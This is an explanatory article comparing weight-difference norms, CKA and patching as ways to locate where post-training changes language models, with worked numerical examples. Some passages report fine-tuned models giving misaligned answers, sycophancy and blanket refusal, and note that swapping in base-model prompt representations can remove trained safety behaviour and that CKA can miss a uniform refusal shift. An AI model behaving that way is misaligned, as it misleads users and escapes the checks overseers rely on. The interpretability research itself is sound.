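# Why weight norms, activation similarity and causal patching disagree about which layers carry alignment

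## The three measurements and what each one is asked to find

A large language model is usually trained in two stages. Pretraining produces a network that continues text, and post-training turns that network into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Because post-training starts from the pretrained weights, researchers can compare the two versions to find which layers account for the difference. They mainly do this in three ways: measuring how much the weights changed, measuring how similar the two models' internal states are, and inserting parts of one model into the other to see how the output changes.

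The three measurements often disagree. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found the largest weight changes and the lowest similarity scores in the last layers of the OLMo 2 family of open models. But swapping blocks of layers between models, and training only selected blocks, pointed to the middle layers. Both results could be correct, because asking where alignment is can mean several different things.

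### The base model and the tuned model

The *base model* is the pretrained network before post-training, and the *tuned model* is the same network afterwards. Post-training usually happens in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning, for instance by direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and rewards the good ones. Some developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after each stage. For example, *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the base, SFT, DPO and final Instruct versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Zhao and colleagues compared base with SFT checkpoints, while other studies use the final Instruct model, so two papers on OLMo 2 may be measuring the effects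 of different amounts of training.

"Alignment" is an even looser term. Depending on the study, it means instruction following, refusal of harmful requests, tone and format, or whatever SFT improves, including school mathematics. A *localization claim* is a statement that particular layers or components carry a behavioural effect of post-training. It can't be tested until the behaviour is specified.

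### Inside a transformer

The model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Each layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token position on its own. Each part computes an update and adds it to a running vector called the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer this way. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

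Layers also contain normalization steps, which rescale vectors to a standard size. Many models normalize the inputs to attention and the MLP. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 normalizes their outputs instead, to make training more stable. The placement determines which changes of scale have any effect. If every number in the matrix that produces the attention output is doubled, a model that normalizes only inputs adds an update twice as large to the stream, while OLMo 2 adds practically the same update as before, even though its weights have changed a lot.

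The weights are the fixed numbers in the checkpoint file. Activations are the vectors the network computes from those weights on a given input, so they change with every prompt. Behaviour is the text the model produces, which researchers reduce to a score, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses or the gap between the logits of two candidate tokens.

Subtracting one network from another makes sense only if their neurons correspond. If two models start from different random weights, neuron 500 in one has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the other. A tuned model inherits its base model's layout and seems to keep it. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, checked this on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Zhou fitted the best single rotation between each pair's activations on half of the prompts, then repeated a patching experiment on the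 other half. The average effect was +1.609 logits without the rotation and +1.615 with it. A global rotation is therefore unlikely to distort the comparison, though individual features could still have drifted.

### What goes in and what comes out

The weight comparison needs only the two checkpoint files. For each layer, it subtracts the base weights from the tuned weights and measures the overall size of the difference as a single number. This is the *raw weight change*, and dividing it by the size of the base weights gives the *relative weight change*. The calculation uses no text, so the result does not depend on whether the behaviour of interest is refusal or arithmetic.

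Centered kernel alignment, or *CKA*, needs text as well. Researchers run the same passages through both models, record a vector for each passage at a given layer, and measure how far passages that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The score ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the two arrangements of vectors match up to a rotation and a uniform change of scale. The score can change with the choice of passages, and it doesn't take the models' answers into account.

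*Patching* means replacing part of one model's computation with the corresponding part from the other and measuring how much this changes a score of the output on a set of prompts. The part can be an activation or the weights of one or more layers, which makes it a *weight transplant*. In both cases the result is a *hybrid* that no one trained. The technique was developed within single models. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running a model on "The Louvre is in", saving its activations, and inserting some of them into a run on "The Colosseum is in" to see whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. With a base and a tuned model, the prompt can stay the same while the activations come from the other model. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that changing the metric or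 the way of corrupting the prompt could lead to different conclusions about which components matter.

### Five questions behind "where"

- Where did the weights move? The weight comparison answers this directly.
- Where do the activations differ? CKA gives one answer, for the passages that went in.
- Which part of the tuned model switches the behaviour on when it goes into the base model? Patching from tuned to base tests this, which is a test of *sufficiency*.
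- Which part of the tuned model switches the behaviour off when the base version replaces it? Patching from base to tuned tests this, which is a test of *necessity*.
- Where does the tuned model compute the behaviour? None of the three measurements settles this alone.

Changes in weights and changes in activations can appear in different layers because each layer works on the output of the layers before it. *HARC* (2026) targeted layers 25 to 28 of a Llama model in training, to bring the internal direction for harmfulness closer to the one for refusal. The two directions moved closer in those layers and also stayed closer in layers 29 to 31, which were outside the trained band. An activation comparison can show plenty of change in these later layers, inherited from the trained ones, even though a weight comparison would show none.

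Sufficiency and necessity are easier to confuse, since patching tests both. If a behaviour needs two parts together, patching either one alone into the base model does not produce it, but removing either from the tuned model breaks it. If either part is enough by itself, patching either one into the base model produces the behaviour, and removing only one from the tuned model does not break it. Heimersheim and Nanda use these AND and OR cases to show that neither test implies the other. Someone who patches in only one direction can miss both parts of the mechanism, or conclude that an important part is dispensable.

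Patching and removal can disagree about the same component in real networks. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) examines a small transformer in which restoring inputs to the second layer's attention brought back a copying behaviour, but removing that attention left the behaviour largely intact. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same disagreement mathematically for a simplified single-block model. In that model, whether a patch succeeds depends on how much the component differs between the donor run and the receiving run, while whether removal does damage depends on how much the component was contributing. Without further assumptions, neither quantity limits the other.

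For tuned behaviours the clearest example so far is the work of Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*. As a model reads a prompt it stores, for each token, vectors called keys and values, through which later tokens draw on earlier ones. Loos and Eberle swapped these stores between models before and after fine-tuning, in both directions, for 12 tasks and three models, two of them from the Qwen family and one Llama. (Their starting models had already been through instruction tuning, so "base" here means only "before this fine-tune".) All four combinations turned up:

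| | Tuned model loses the behaviour without its own store | Tuned model largely keeps the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Store switches the behaviour on in the base model** | Answering in German, blanket refusal, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning on Llama |
| **Store does not switch it on** | Misaligned answers on Qwen, when the patch leaves out the last prompt token | JSON extraction, semantic parsing |

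The cells simplify the data. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, one Qwen model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model gave none on its own, but 4.8% of its answers were misaligned when it used the tuned model's complete store. The store can fairly be called "sufficient", though only to a degree. The pattern also depends on how the model is trained. With higher learning rates, or with training of all the weights instead of small add-on matrices (LoRA), response habits such as answering in German moved towards the cell where the tuned model no longer relies on its store.

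Most people who ask where alignment is located in a model want to know which layers compute it, and this is the hardest question to answer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. If a simple classifier can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse, then refusal is decodable at that layer, but an earlier layer may have computed the decision. Changing the activations and seeing refusal change is better evidence, but it shows only that intervening at that layer affects refusal under the test conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a late activation already contains the results of everything upstream, so patching it can restore a behaviour whose decisive step happened many layers earlier.

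*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) transplants weights, one attention head or neuron at a time, and compares the results with activation patching. In its account of instruction following, components in shallow layers are the candidate sources of the signal, attention heads in the middle layers gather and route it, and later components turn it into output. On that account, there are at least three defensible answers to which layer carries instruction following. These results need some caution because the main score measures the recovery of an internal direction linked to instructions rather than the generated text. In Zhou's experiments, the late layers of a mathematics-tuned Llama shifted the output about as much when they worked on the base model's earlier activations as when they worked on those of the tuned model, while the late layers of instruction-tuned versions lost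 much of their effect. A large effect in late layers may therefore depend heavily on how tuning changed the earlier layers, or very little.

### What the answer is for

One use is choosing which layers to train or freeze. Published results favour different layers. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports that, in preference tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, training the bottom layers brought substantial gains and training the top layers brought little. Zhao and colleagues got their best mathematics scores from training blocks in or around the middle, and poor scores from training the bottom block alone. These two studies differ in model, task and training method, so their results need not contradict each other. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared many fine-tuned models and found that weight change somewhat past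 the midpoint correlated most strongly with accuracy gains, though the correlation could have several causes. Selective training does not really answer any of the five questions. Because it forces the change into the layers left free, it shows where training *can* install a behaviour, which may not be where ordinary training of the whole network put it.

Another use is checking whether later fine-tuning has damaged safety behaviour. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses a CKA-based distance to measure how far fine-tuning shifted each layer on harmful prompts, then divides that by the shift on harmless ones. The ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 of a 3-billion-parameter model and ran from 1.25 to 1.50 across layers 15 to 19 of a 7-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, a classifier on the activations could still pick out harmful requests with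 a score of 0.98 in both models, so both still encoded which requests were harmful. The ratio helps identify which layers to investigate, but patching is needed to test whether restoring them would restore refusal.

Another aim is explanation for its own sake, which tends to have practical uses before long. Loos and Eberle found that the misalignment in their fine-tuned models was largely in the stored representations of prompt tokens, concentrated at a few positions. If so, an operator could suppress some of it by having the base model process the prompt and the tuned model respond from the base model's representations. They note that this swap can also remove safety behaviour that was deliberately trained in.

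## Weight-difference norms and the effects of scale, size and precision

Comparing the weights of two 8-billion-parameter models yields about 8 billion small differences, but a profile over 32 layers contains only 32 numbers. Researchers therefore have to summarize each layer's differences in one number, and their choice of summary can change which layer ranks highest.

### Four norms and what each one measures

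- The *raw weight change* (the Frobenius norm of the difference) is the square root of the summed squared entries. It measures how far the matrix moved in total, so a larger matrix scores higher even if its individual weights moved no further.
- The *root-mean-square change*, or RMS change, is the raw change divided by the square root of the number of entries. It gives the typical movement of a single weight.
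- The *relative weight change* is the raw change divided by the Frobenius norm of the base matrix.
- The *spectral norm* of the difference is the largest factor by which the difference matrix can stretch any input vector. It gives the biggest effect the change could have on the matrix's output, for an input of length 1.

The shapes of the matrices in Llama-3.1-8B show how much these can differ. Suppose training moved every weight up or down by 0.0001, and that a typical weight is 0.02. The figures below are illustrative calculations, not measurements of a real checkpoint.

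| Matrix | Shape | Raw change | RMS change | Relative change | Spectral norm, random signs | Spectral norm, all signs equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4096 × 4096 | 0.41 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.013 | 0.41 |
| Key | 4096 × 1024 | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| One MLP matrix | 4096 × 14336 | 0.77 | 0.0001 | 0.5% | 0.018 | 0.77 |

The MLP matrix's raw change was almost four times the key matrix's, though every weight in both moved by the same amount. The token embedding matrix, which has 128,256 rows, would have a raw change of 2.3. Matrix size distorts comparisons between attention and the MLP, between a layer and the embeddings, and between models of different widths. Comparisons of one component across layers are unaffected because the component's shape stays the same, as with the query matrix in all 32 layers.

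The last two columns differ only in the signs of the changes. With random signs, the changes mostly cancel in any given output, and a standard approximation (entry size times the sum of the square roots of the two dimensions) gives a spectral norm of 0.013 for the query difference. If all the signs are equal, the difference has rank one, so it responds to a single input direction and changes the output in a single direction. Its spectral norm rises to 0.41, 32 times as large, while the other three measures stay the same.

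For an input of length 1 in a random direction, both versions change the output of the query matrix by about 0.0064 on average. The Frobenius norm describes this average over all directions, while the spectral norm describes the direction where the change is largest. Neither is the "true" size of the change, because real activations heavily favour some directions and the actual effect therefore also depends on the inputs.

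Real updates lie between the two extremes. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compares fine-tuning updates with random noise on measures including the stable rank, the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm. In the query example, the stable rank is about 1,000 for random signs and 1 for equal signs. In the paper, it was 4.5 times lower than for noise in supervised fine-tuning of a Qwen model, and 10 to 17 times lower in updates to SmolLM2, a family of small models. At a fixed Frobenius norm, this means the spectral norm was roughly two to four times higher than for noise. Fine-tuning therefore concentrates its changes in some directions, but far less than a rank-one change would.

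### From matrices to a layer score

A Llama layer has seven weight matrices: query, key, value and output in the attention part, and gate, up and down in the MLP. A single score for the layer depends on how these are combined. Zhao and colleagues square the raw changes, add them up and take the square root, but only for the four attention matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, those four hold 19% of the layer's matrix weights. If every weight changes by 0.0001, the score is 0.65 for the attention matrices and 1.48 for all seven. A change confined to the MLP would leave the attention-only score at zero.

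Relative changes are harder to combine. One option is to divide the layer's total raw change by the norm of all its base weights. Another is to average the relative changes of its matrices, which counts the small key matrix as much as an MLP matrix 14 times its size.

Relative change is also distorted by the size of the base weights. A change of 0.0001 is 0.5% of a weight of 0.02 but only 0.01% of a normalization gain of 1. (Gains are the learned factors, one per coordinate, by which a normalization step multiplies its rescaled vector.) If a Llama layer's score is the unweighted average over its seven matrices and two gain vectors, the gain vectors lower it from 0.5% to 0.39%, although they contain only about 8,000 of the layer's 218 million parameters.

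The same effect appears between models. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, report a median weight size of 0.0177 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.0099 for Qwen2.5-7B. A change of 0.0001 is 0.6% of the median weight in the smaller model and 1.0% in the larger. Someone comparing relative changes could conclude that tuning altered the larger model more, when its weights were already smaller after pretraining.

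### Rescalings that leave the model unchanged

The size of a weight is partly arbitrary. In several places a transformer multiplies one set of weights by another, and one set can grow while the other shrinks without any effect on the output. For a model like Llama, which normalizes the inputs to attention and the MLP, four such rescalings are exact for any positive factor *c*, apart from rounding:

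| Multiply by *c* | Divide by *c* | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization gain | The matrices that read the normalized vector | All of them change together: query, key and value in attention, gate and up in the MLP |
| Query matrix | Key matrix | Only their product enters the attention score; query heads that share a key head need the same factor |
| Value matrix | Output matrix | Attention only takes weighted averages of the values, which preserves the factor |
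| MLP up matrix | MLP down matrix | The gate matrix stays as it is, because its output passes through a nonlinear function |

Doubling the up matrix and halving the down matrix in both the base and the tuned model doesn't change how either model behaves. But in the running example, the raw change of the up matrix rises from 0.77 to 1.53 and that of the down matrix falls to 0.38, so the combined score of the three MLP matrices rises from 1.33 to 1.76. The RMS change and spectral norm of each matrix shift by the same factor as its raw change.

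Rescaling a whole matrix by one factor leaves its relative change the same, because the numerator and denominator scale together. This is the best argument for using relative change. However, a pooled relative change for the whole layer still changes, because rescaling alters how much each matrix contributes to the total. If the factor differs between MLP neurons, even the relative change of a single matrix may change.

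A rescaling that affects only the tuned model is worse, because it increases the weight-difference norm without changing the model's behavior. If the tuned model differed from the base model only in having an up matrix 1% larger and a down matrix correspondingly smaller, the two would give identical answers. Yet with typical weights of 0.02, the raw norm of each matrix's change would be about 1.5, twice the norm produced by moving every weight by 0.0001.

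Training probably doesn't produce much of this rescaling. The loss stays constant along a rescaling, so the gradient has no component in that direction, and plain gradient descent with small steps hardly moves along it. This may not hold for Adam, the usual optimizer, because it scales each weight's step separately. In OLMo 2, which normalizes outputs, the scale of the attention output matrix can also drift on its own.

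In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated the value and output matrices of selected layers so that the two rotations cancelled and the model computed exactly what it had before. Applying the same rotation to the base and the tuned model leaves all four norms unchanged, but it changes the individual entries and therefore any count of how many weights moved.

### How the optimizer shapes the profile

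Under plain gradient descent, each step equals the gradient times the learning rate, so the weight profile would roughly show where the training signal was strongest. But developers train language models almost exclusively with variants of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The step is the learning rate times the first average divided by the square root of the second, so larger gradients don't necessarily produce larger steps.

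Dividing one by the other removes the scale. If all gradients in a layer were ten times smaller, the numerator and denominator would both shrink tenfold and the step would stay the same, as long as the gradients remained well above a tiny constant that Adam adds to the denominator. If a gradient never changes, every step equals the learning rate. Miahi and Belilovsky derive an upper limit on the step of 10 times the learning rate for the default settings in PyTorch, the standard training library, and of about 1.4 times for the settings common in language-model training. They also designed a sequence of gradients to push up the ratio of step to learning rate under the default settings, and it peaked at 6.57. They expect the ratio to stay near 1 in ordinary training but have not measured it directly.

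Under Adam, some weights move further than others mainly because their gradients keep the same sign more consistently. In the reinforcement learning runs, which took 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, a weight pushed in the same direction at every step would end up 0.0012 from where it started. A weight whose steps had random signs would typically end up about 0.00006 away, a twentieth of that distance. A layer with a large weight change may therefore have had consistent gradients rather than large ones.

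Zhao and colleagues tentatively attribute the larger weight changes they found in late layers to a training signal that is strongest at the output and weakens on its way back through the network. Under Adam, however, a weaker gradient doesn't by itself mean a smaller step. Their explanation could still work if the signal also becomes noisier on the way back, so that early layers receive less consistent gradients. That would have to be measured separately, because it can't be determined from the weight changes.

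Weight decay also changes the weights, shrinking each one at every step by a fixed fraction equal to the learning rate times a decay coefficient. This adds most to the raw change where the base weights are largest, and adds the same amount to the relative change everywhere. With a coefficient of 0.1, the 400 steps above would shrink the weights by a negligible 0.012%. A longer supervised run of 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00002 would shrink them by 1%, enough to contribute noticeably to the profile even though this shrinkage is unrelated to the training examples.

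LoRA freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it, so the difference has a low rank, often 8 or 16. Adam's near-uniform steps apply to the thin matrices, and how much the full matrix changes depends on the size of both. A rank-8 difference with a raw change of 0.41 must have a spectral norm of at least 0.14, more than ten times the figure for random signs. Any matrix the developer left out of LoRA has a difference of exactly zero.

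Two models can have very different updates of this kind and still behave alike. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* mapped hundreds of fine-tuned models by the probabilities they assign to texts. On that map, LoRA-trained models followed almost exactly the same paths during training as fully fine-tuned ones. Ranking the two kinds of model by spectral norm would reflect the training method more than what the models learned.

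### What rounding removes

Developers usually publish weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with 7 bits for the fraction. The format has 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the size of the number. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, compared with 0.004 just below 1 and 0.008 just above it.

If a base weight is exactly one of these values and training moves it by less than half a gap, saving it in bfloat16 rounds it back to its original value. The movement of 0.0001 from the running example would be saved as 0.00012 for a weight of 0.02 and as zero for a weight of 0.04. A normalization gain of 1 has to move by at least 0.002 before its saved value changes, and 400 steps in the same direction at the learning rate above would not move it that far.

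Because rounding has a threshold, it can exaggerate differences between layers. For example, two query matrices might have all their weights close to 0.02. If training moves the weights of one by 0.00005 and those of the other by 0.00007, the true raw changes are 0.20 and 0.29, but after rounding they become 0 and 0.50. Real matrices contain weights of many sizes, so the effect is less abrupt, but layers with larger weights overall will still lose more of their change to rounding.

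How much of an update is lost to rounding depends on how the training software stores the weights. The software commonly keeps a master copy in a 32-bit format and converts it to bfloat16 for each pass through the network. Small updates accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. Miahi and Belilovsky estimate that this takes about 13 steps in the same direction for a weight of 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.000003. In five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that 99.3% to 99.4% of weights were unchanged per step in a 30-billion-parameter model across five reinforcement learning set-ups. It attributes this to the conversion to bfloat16, because the 32-bit updates were not sparse.

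Numerical precision can affect the training as well as the later measurement. If the optimizer updates the bfloat16 weights directly, without a master copy, the small steps are permanently lost. Developers can compensate with larger steps. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) finds that direct bfloat16 updates need higher learning rates than updates to a 32-bit master copy. Even with a master copy, rounding can slow training. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports that at learning rates around 0.000001, bfloat16 runs needed more iterations to reach the same reward than runs in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer spacing.

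### Sparse updates after reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made these effects important for localization. The paper compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, in which it included preference methods such as DPO, and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero still shared 86% of its weights with its base model after more than 8,000 training steps. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% of the weights were unchanged.

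They also trained two models a second time, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run and freezing the rest. The retrained models did slightly better on the test sets (for one model, 72.2% against 69.8% in mathematics), and every weight was within 0.0001 of its value from the first run. That tolerance is loose, because it is close to a full rounding gap for a weight of 0.02, but the test scores make it unlikely that the frozen weights mattered much to the training.

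The first correction was to how unchanged weights were counted. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, where the gaps between representable values grow with the size of the number. Under that tolerance, 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, though about 134 bfloat16 gaps separate them. Zhu and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged only if its stored value was identical, and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

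The contrast still holds, though some of the levels are lower. Zhu and colleagues mostly examined different checkpoints, so the lower levels don't necessarily come from the counting rule. For weights above about 0.002, adjacent bfloat16 values are more than 0.00001 apart, so the old rule could only miss changes in smaller weights. Those make up perhaps a tenth of a typical model, based on the weight sizes that Miahi and Belilovsky report.

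Two experiments suggest that most of the sparsity comes from rounding. Most of it disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that it largely disappeared when the weights were stored in 32 bits. An "unchanged" weight is therefore better described as one that moved by less than roughly 0.2% to 0.4% of its own size.

Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that precision only amplifies a pattern already present in the training. Their software accumulated updates in 32 bits, so if a weight still had its old value at the end, its net update must have been small. The changed weights also overlapped between five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. For the query matrix of one middle layer, the overlap (the number of weights changed in both runs divided by the number changed in either) was 0.58,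 against 0.43 expected by chance. From this they conclude that the pretrained model biases reinforcement learning towards certain weights.

The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five runs start from the same weights and small weights cross a rounding threshold more easily than large ones. Even if the underlying 32-bit updates had no pattern, the same small weights would tend to register as changed in every run, and the chance baseline doesn't account for this. Zhu and colleagues find that small weights change more often than chance would predict, and they attribute this partly to rounding.

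They also tested their explanation by rotating or reordering the weights in two layers before training. The overlap with an unmodified run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. But a rotation gives every entry a new value, which also changes which weights are small, so rounding alone could produce the same drop. Comparing the 32-bit master copies would help separate the two explanations.

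The share of weights that fine-tuning changes does not depend only on whether the method is supervised or reinforcement learning. Mukherjee and colleagues found 91% of the weights unchanged in a Qwen model whose developers had used supervised fine-tuning on its own correct answers. After DPO on data unlike anything the model had been trained to produce, only 7% to 8% of the weights were unchanged. They conclude that the main factor is how close the training data are to what the model would already have written. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasize the learning rate more, which is usually lower in reinforcement learning because higher rates make training unstable (in their runs, above about 0.000005). The two accounts are compatible, since familiar data should produce less consistent updates and a low learning rate makes every update smaller.

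When a model runs in bfloat16, an update that disappears in rounding has no effect on any answer, because the network multiplies with the rounded weights. A zero difference between the released weights therefore means that the weight itself doesn't contribute to the change in behaviour. Measuring how training changed the weights before rounding requires the 32-bit master weights, which developers rarely publish.

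### Layer profiles after supervised tuning and reinforcement learning

With supervised fine-tuning, the raw weight change tends to grow towards the output. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* shows this for base models of around 7 billion parameters from several families, and Zhao and colleagues report a similar rise for OLMo 2. Both profiles show raw change, so larger base weights in the upper layers could account for some of the slope, and a profile of change relative to the base weights could be flatter.

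Most of the evidence on reinforcement learning uses quantities other than weight-difference norms. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the share of unchanged weights in each layer of a DPO model and of a model trained with PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. The share was similar in nearly all layers and matrices. The exception was the normalization gains, which barely changed. Rounding is probably part of the reason, because bfloat16 values are widely spaced near 1.

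An even share of changed weights doesn't imply an even norm. If 20% of the weights change in each of two layers, by one rounding gap in the first and by five in the second, the raw change is five times larger in the second. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the updates had at least 99% of the maximum possible rank, which they take to mean that the changes span almost the whole space available to each matrix. But a matrix with hundreds of scattered changes in every row will have nearly full rank almost automatically. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, a simple count of this sort gave the Qwen update 97% of full rank and pure noise 99.6%, while the stable rank separated them clearly.

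Zhu and colleagues compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning across all layers, using the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. Their measure, spectral drift, is the total shift in the singular values divided by the norm of the base matrix. In Qwen3-8B, drift was minimal throughout the model after reinforcement learning and much larger after supervised fine-tuning. Llama models tuned with DPO also kept nearly the same singular values.

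Spectral drift cannot exceed the relative weight change, so a large drift guarantees a large relative change. But a large relative change can produce little drift, because a matrix can rotate far without its singular values changing. Zhu and colleagues checked for rotation separately and found that the main directions of the matrices turned only slightly in reinforcement learning. The changes were therefore probably small in the directions where each matrix has its strongest effect, but this doesn't show how the raw change is distributed over the layers.

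| Work | Training | What it measured in each layer | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* | Supervised | Raw weight change | Rises towards the output |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | DPO and PRIME | Share of unchanged weights | Nearly even, except for normalization gains |
| Zhu and colleagues | Supervised and reinforcement learning | Spectral drift and rotation of the main directions | Larger after supervised tuning, small throughout after reinforcement learning |

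These results don't establish that supervised tuning changes the late layers while reinforcement learning spreads its changes evenly, because the late-layer rise and the even spread were measured in different quantities. The closest to a controlled comparison in this work is between two models that other researchers had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base to similar mathematics scores, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. The supervised model kept 18.8% of its weights unchanged, and the reinforcement learning model kept 68.3%. Because the scores are similar, the difference is less likely to come from one model having learned more, but the learning rate and the training data could still explain much of it.

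## How CKA and related indices compare the activations of two models

Researchers usually compute CKA in its linear form, which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing neural networks.

### Computing linear CKA

1. Run the same *n* inputs through the base and the tuned model, and record one vector per input at the chosen layer.
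2. Stack the base model's vectors as the rows of a matrix X and the tuned model's as the rows of Y.
3. Centre both matrices by subtracting each column's mean, so that the average row is zero.
4. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two *n* × *n* tables, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, known as Gram matrices. An entry is large and positive if the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average.
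5. Multiply K and L entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the Frobenius norms of the two tables.

In symbols, with ⟨K, L⟩ for the sum of the products and ‖·‖ for the Frobenius norm:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each written out as one long vector. The second form uses the cross-covariance XᵀY (strictly, a multiple of it), which compares every coordinate of the base model with every coordinate of the tuned model across the inputs:

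CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The two forms always give the same value, because the sum of the products of matching entries in K and L equals the sum of the squared entries of XᵀY. They need different amounts of memory. With 75,000 inputs and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a Gram matrix has 5.6 billion entries and the cross-covariance matrix has about 17 million. With 1,000 inputs, the Gram matrix is smaller. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, reduce memory use further by averaging the terms of the formula over batches of 256 inputs.

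"Linear" refers to the dot product in step 4. Some researchers replace it with a similarity that falls off with distance, and Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both versions in most of their experiments. But *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that variants of CKA can give different outputs on the same data, so researchers need to specify which one they used.

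### Tokens or texts as rows

Before computing CKA, researchers must decide what counts as one input. Zhao and colleagues averaged the token vectors in each text, so each text became one row, and used 1,000 texts per dataset. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, made every token a row to avoid losing information by averaging. Another option is to keep only the last token of each prompt, where the model begins its answer.

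Averaging activations across a prompt's tokens can hide a change that affects only a few of them. If tuning alters the vector at one position of a 200-token prompt, the average moves by only a 200th as much. Loos and Eberle found misalignment concentrated at a few prompt positions, so averaging could easily hide the change behind a real tuned behaviour.

### A four-point example

Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, and the base model represents four texts as (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). These points already average to zero.

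If tuning stretches the second axis by 3, the tuned vectors are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,3) and (0,−3). XᵀY is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 6, so its squared norm is 4 + 36 = 40. XᵀX has diagonal entries 2 and 2 and a norm of 2.83, while YᵀY has diagonal entries 2 and 18 and a norm of 18.11. CKA is therefore 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) = 0.78. Yet each tuned vector points in the same direction as its base vector, so the cosine similarity is 1 for all four texts.

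If tuning instead adds (5,0) to every point, the tuned vectors are (6,0), (4,0), (5,1) and (5,−1). Centring subtracts the (5,0) again, so CKA is exactly 1 and does not detect the shift. The four cosine similarities are now 1, −1, 0.20 and 0.20, with a mean of about 0.10, so cosine similarity does detect the shift, although it did not detect the stretch at all.

### The constant-shift blind spot

CKA does not change when activations are shifted by a constant, rotated or uniformly scaled. If a tuned model only adds one fixed vector to every activation at a layer, that layer scores 1 however much the behaviour changes. In an extreme case, a vector added after the last layer could favour one word so strongly that the model answers every prompt with it, and CKA would still be 1.

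Ignoring a shift in average activations makes sense for two networks trained from different random weights, since there is no reason to expect their averages to match. But a tuned model starts from its base model's average, so a shift in that average is an effect of training and can affect later layers.

Researchers often describe a tuned behaviour as a single direction in activation space. *HARC*, for example, used one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. If tuning moved the activations for all prompts equally far along a refusal direction, the model might refuse everything without any drop in CKA at that layer. Blanket refusal and answering in German, two of the behaviours that Loos and Eberle trained, could plausibly come from such a constant shift because they apply to every prompt, but this would need to be measured. CKA might fall only in later layers, where nonlinear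 steps have made the shift vary between inputs.

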